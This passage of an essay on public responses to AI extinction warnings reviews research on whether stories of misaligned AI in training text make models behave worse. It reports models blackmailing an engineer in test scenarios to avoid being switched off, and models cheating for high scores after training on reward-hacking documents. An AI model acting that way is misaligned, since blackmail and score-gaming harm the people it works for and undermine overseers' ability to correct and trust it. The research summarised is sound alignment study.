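People therefore do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between present and future risks. But the experiments measured concern, not helplessness or action. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A regulator with only ten inspectors may have to choose which risks to investigate, even if voters worry about both.

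Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and research groups, argued from their own message testing that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. They found that people were more concerned by more immediate harms, such as job loss or damage to relationships and mental health. Their work came out ten months before Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a surge of public attention to the risk of extinction. It is too early to tell whether that attention will last.

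Surveys suggest that many people feel they have little control over AI but are not resigned to it. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that about six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and that more than half wanted more control. Nearly half of the AI experts it surveyed also felt they had little or no control, so the feeling can't come only from ignorance of the technology.

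A survey can't show whether feeling powerless stops people from acting, because people who have tried and failed will also feel powerless. An experiment could show more, for example by giving some workers a real say over how their workplace uses AI and counting how many later take part in other decisions about technology.

### Warnings in the text that trains AI

Language models learn from human writing, including predictions that AI will turn against people. If a model learns from these predictions how an AI system behaves, pessimism about AI could become self-fulfilling. The Sydney persona suggested this was possible when it spread from one company's chatbot to other models through online text.

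Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. The table shows the share of bad choices each model made.

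| Training text | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of bad AI made the model slightly worse in similar situations and no worse in others. Stories of good AI helped far more than removing the subject did. Many of these stories described an AI system that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so the model improved by reading about the danger together with a good response to it.

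After the kind of further training that companies use to make models helpful and safe, the model first trained on text about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one first trained only on ordinary text. This result is harder to explain as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that plenty of examples of bad behaviour in a model's training text may make that behaviour easier to train away.

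OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similar experiment on a larger model. The stories affected the model's answers to questions like those in the earlier experiment, but the effect mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, models trained on either kind of story generally behaved as well as or better than a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their behavior did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI left out its usual safety training, so the results do not show how these stories would affect a finished product.

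Good stories did help in another company's tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing an engineer in imaginary scenarios, for example to avoid being switched off. Training on documents about the company's principles and on stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers think earlier models had probably learned from science fiction to expect AI to behave badly. Their results are good evidence that hopeful stories can help, but weaker evidence that frightening ones caused the problem.

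In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project accept that training a model on text about misaligned AI can make it more misaligned, but doubt that this matters much in practice. They point to an earlier Anthropic experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. It showed that training a model on documents about an AI system that cheats to earn a high score could make the model cheat more, but that even simple further training greatly reduced the cheating.

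None of this is a good reason to stop writing about the danger, because the public cannot respond to a danger it doesn't know about. Developers decide what text their models learn from, so they can remove harmful stories or add better ones.

### From individuals to societies

Most of these experiments measure what individuals do within about an hour, and a society's response can differ greatly from the average person's. Suppose that 100,000 of a million people would write to their representatives about AI. An alarming article discourages 10,000 of them, but it also turns 100 readers into campaigners, who each persuade 500 others to write. An experiment with 1,000 readers would probably include no campaigners and show a 10% drop in letter-writing, even though letters from the whole society would rise by 40%.

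The experiment's estimate of lost letters could also be far too low if the article discouraged the few people who would have organised everyone else.

How much a small effect matters depends on how a society makes decisions. Austria's vote against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant would have gone the other way if one voter in 200 had changed sides. In a country whose government ignores public opinion, a much larger change might achieve nothing.

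Unlike the dogs in the laboratory, societies can also change the conditions that make people helpless. Employees can bargain for the right to overrule a program, and legislators can give people a right to appeal automated decisions. If Maier and Seligman are correct, a right to appeal will encourage people to keep trying only if some appeals succeed.
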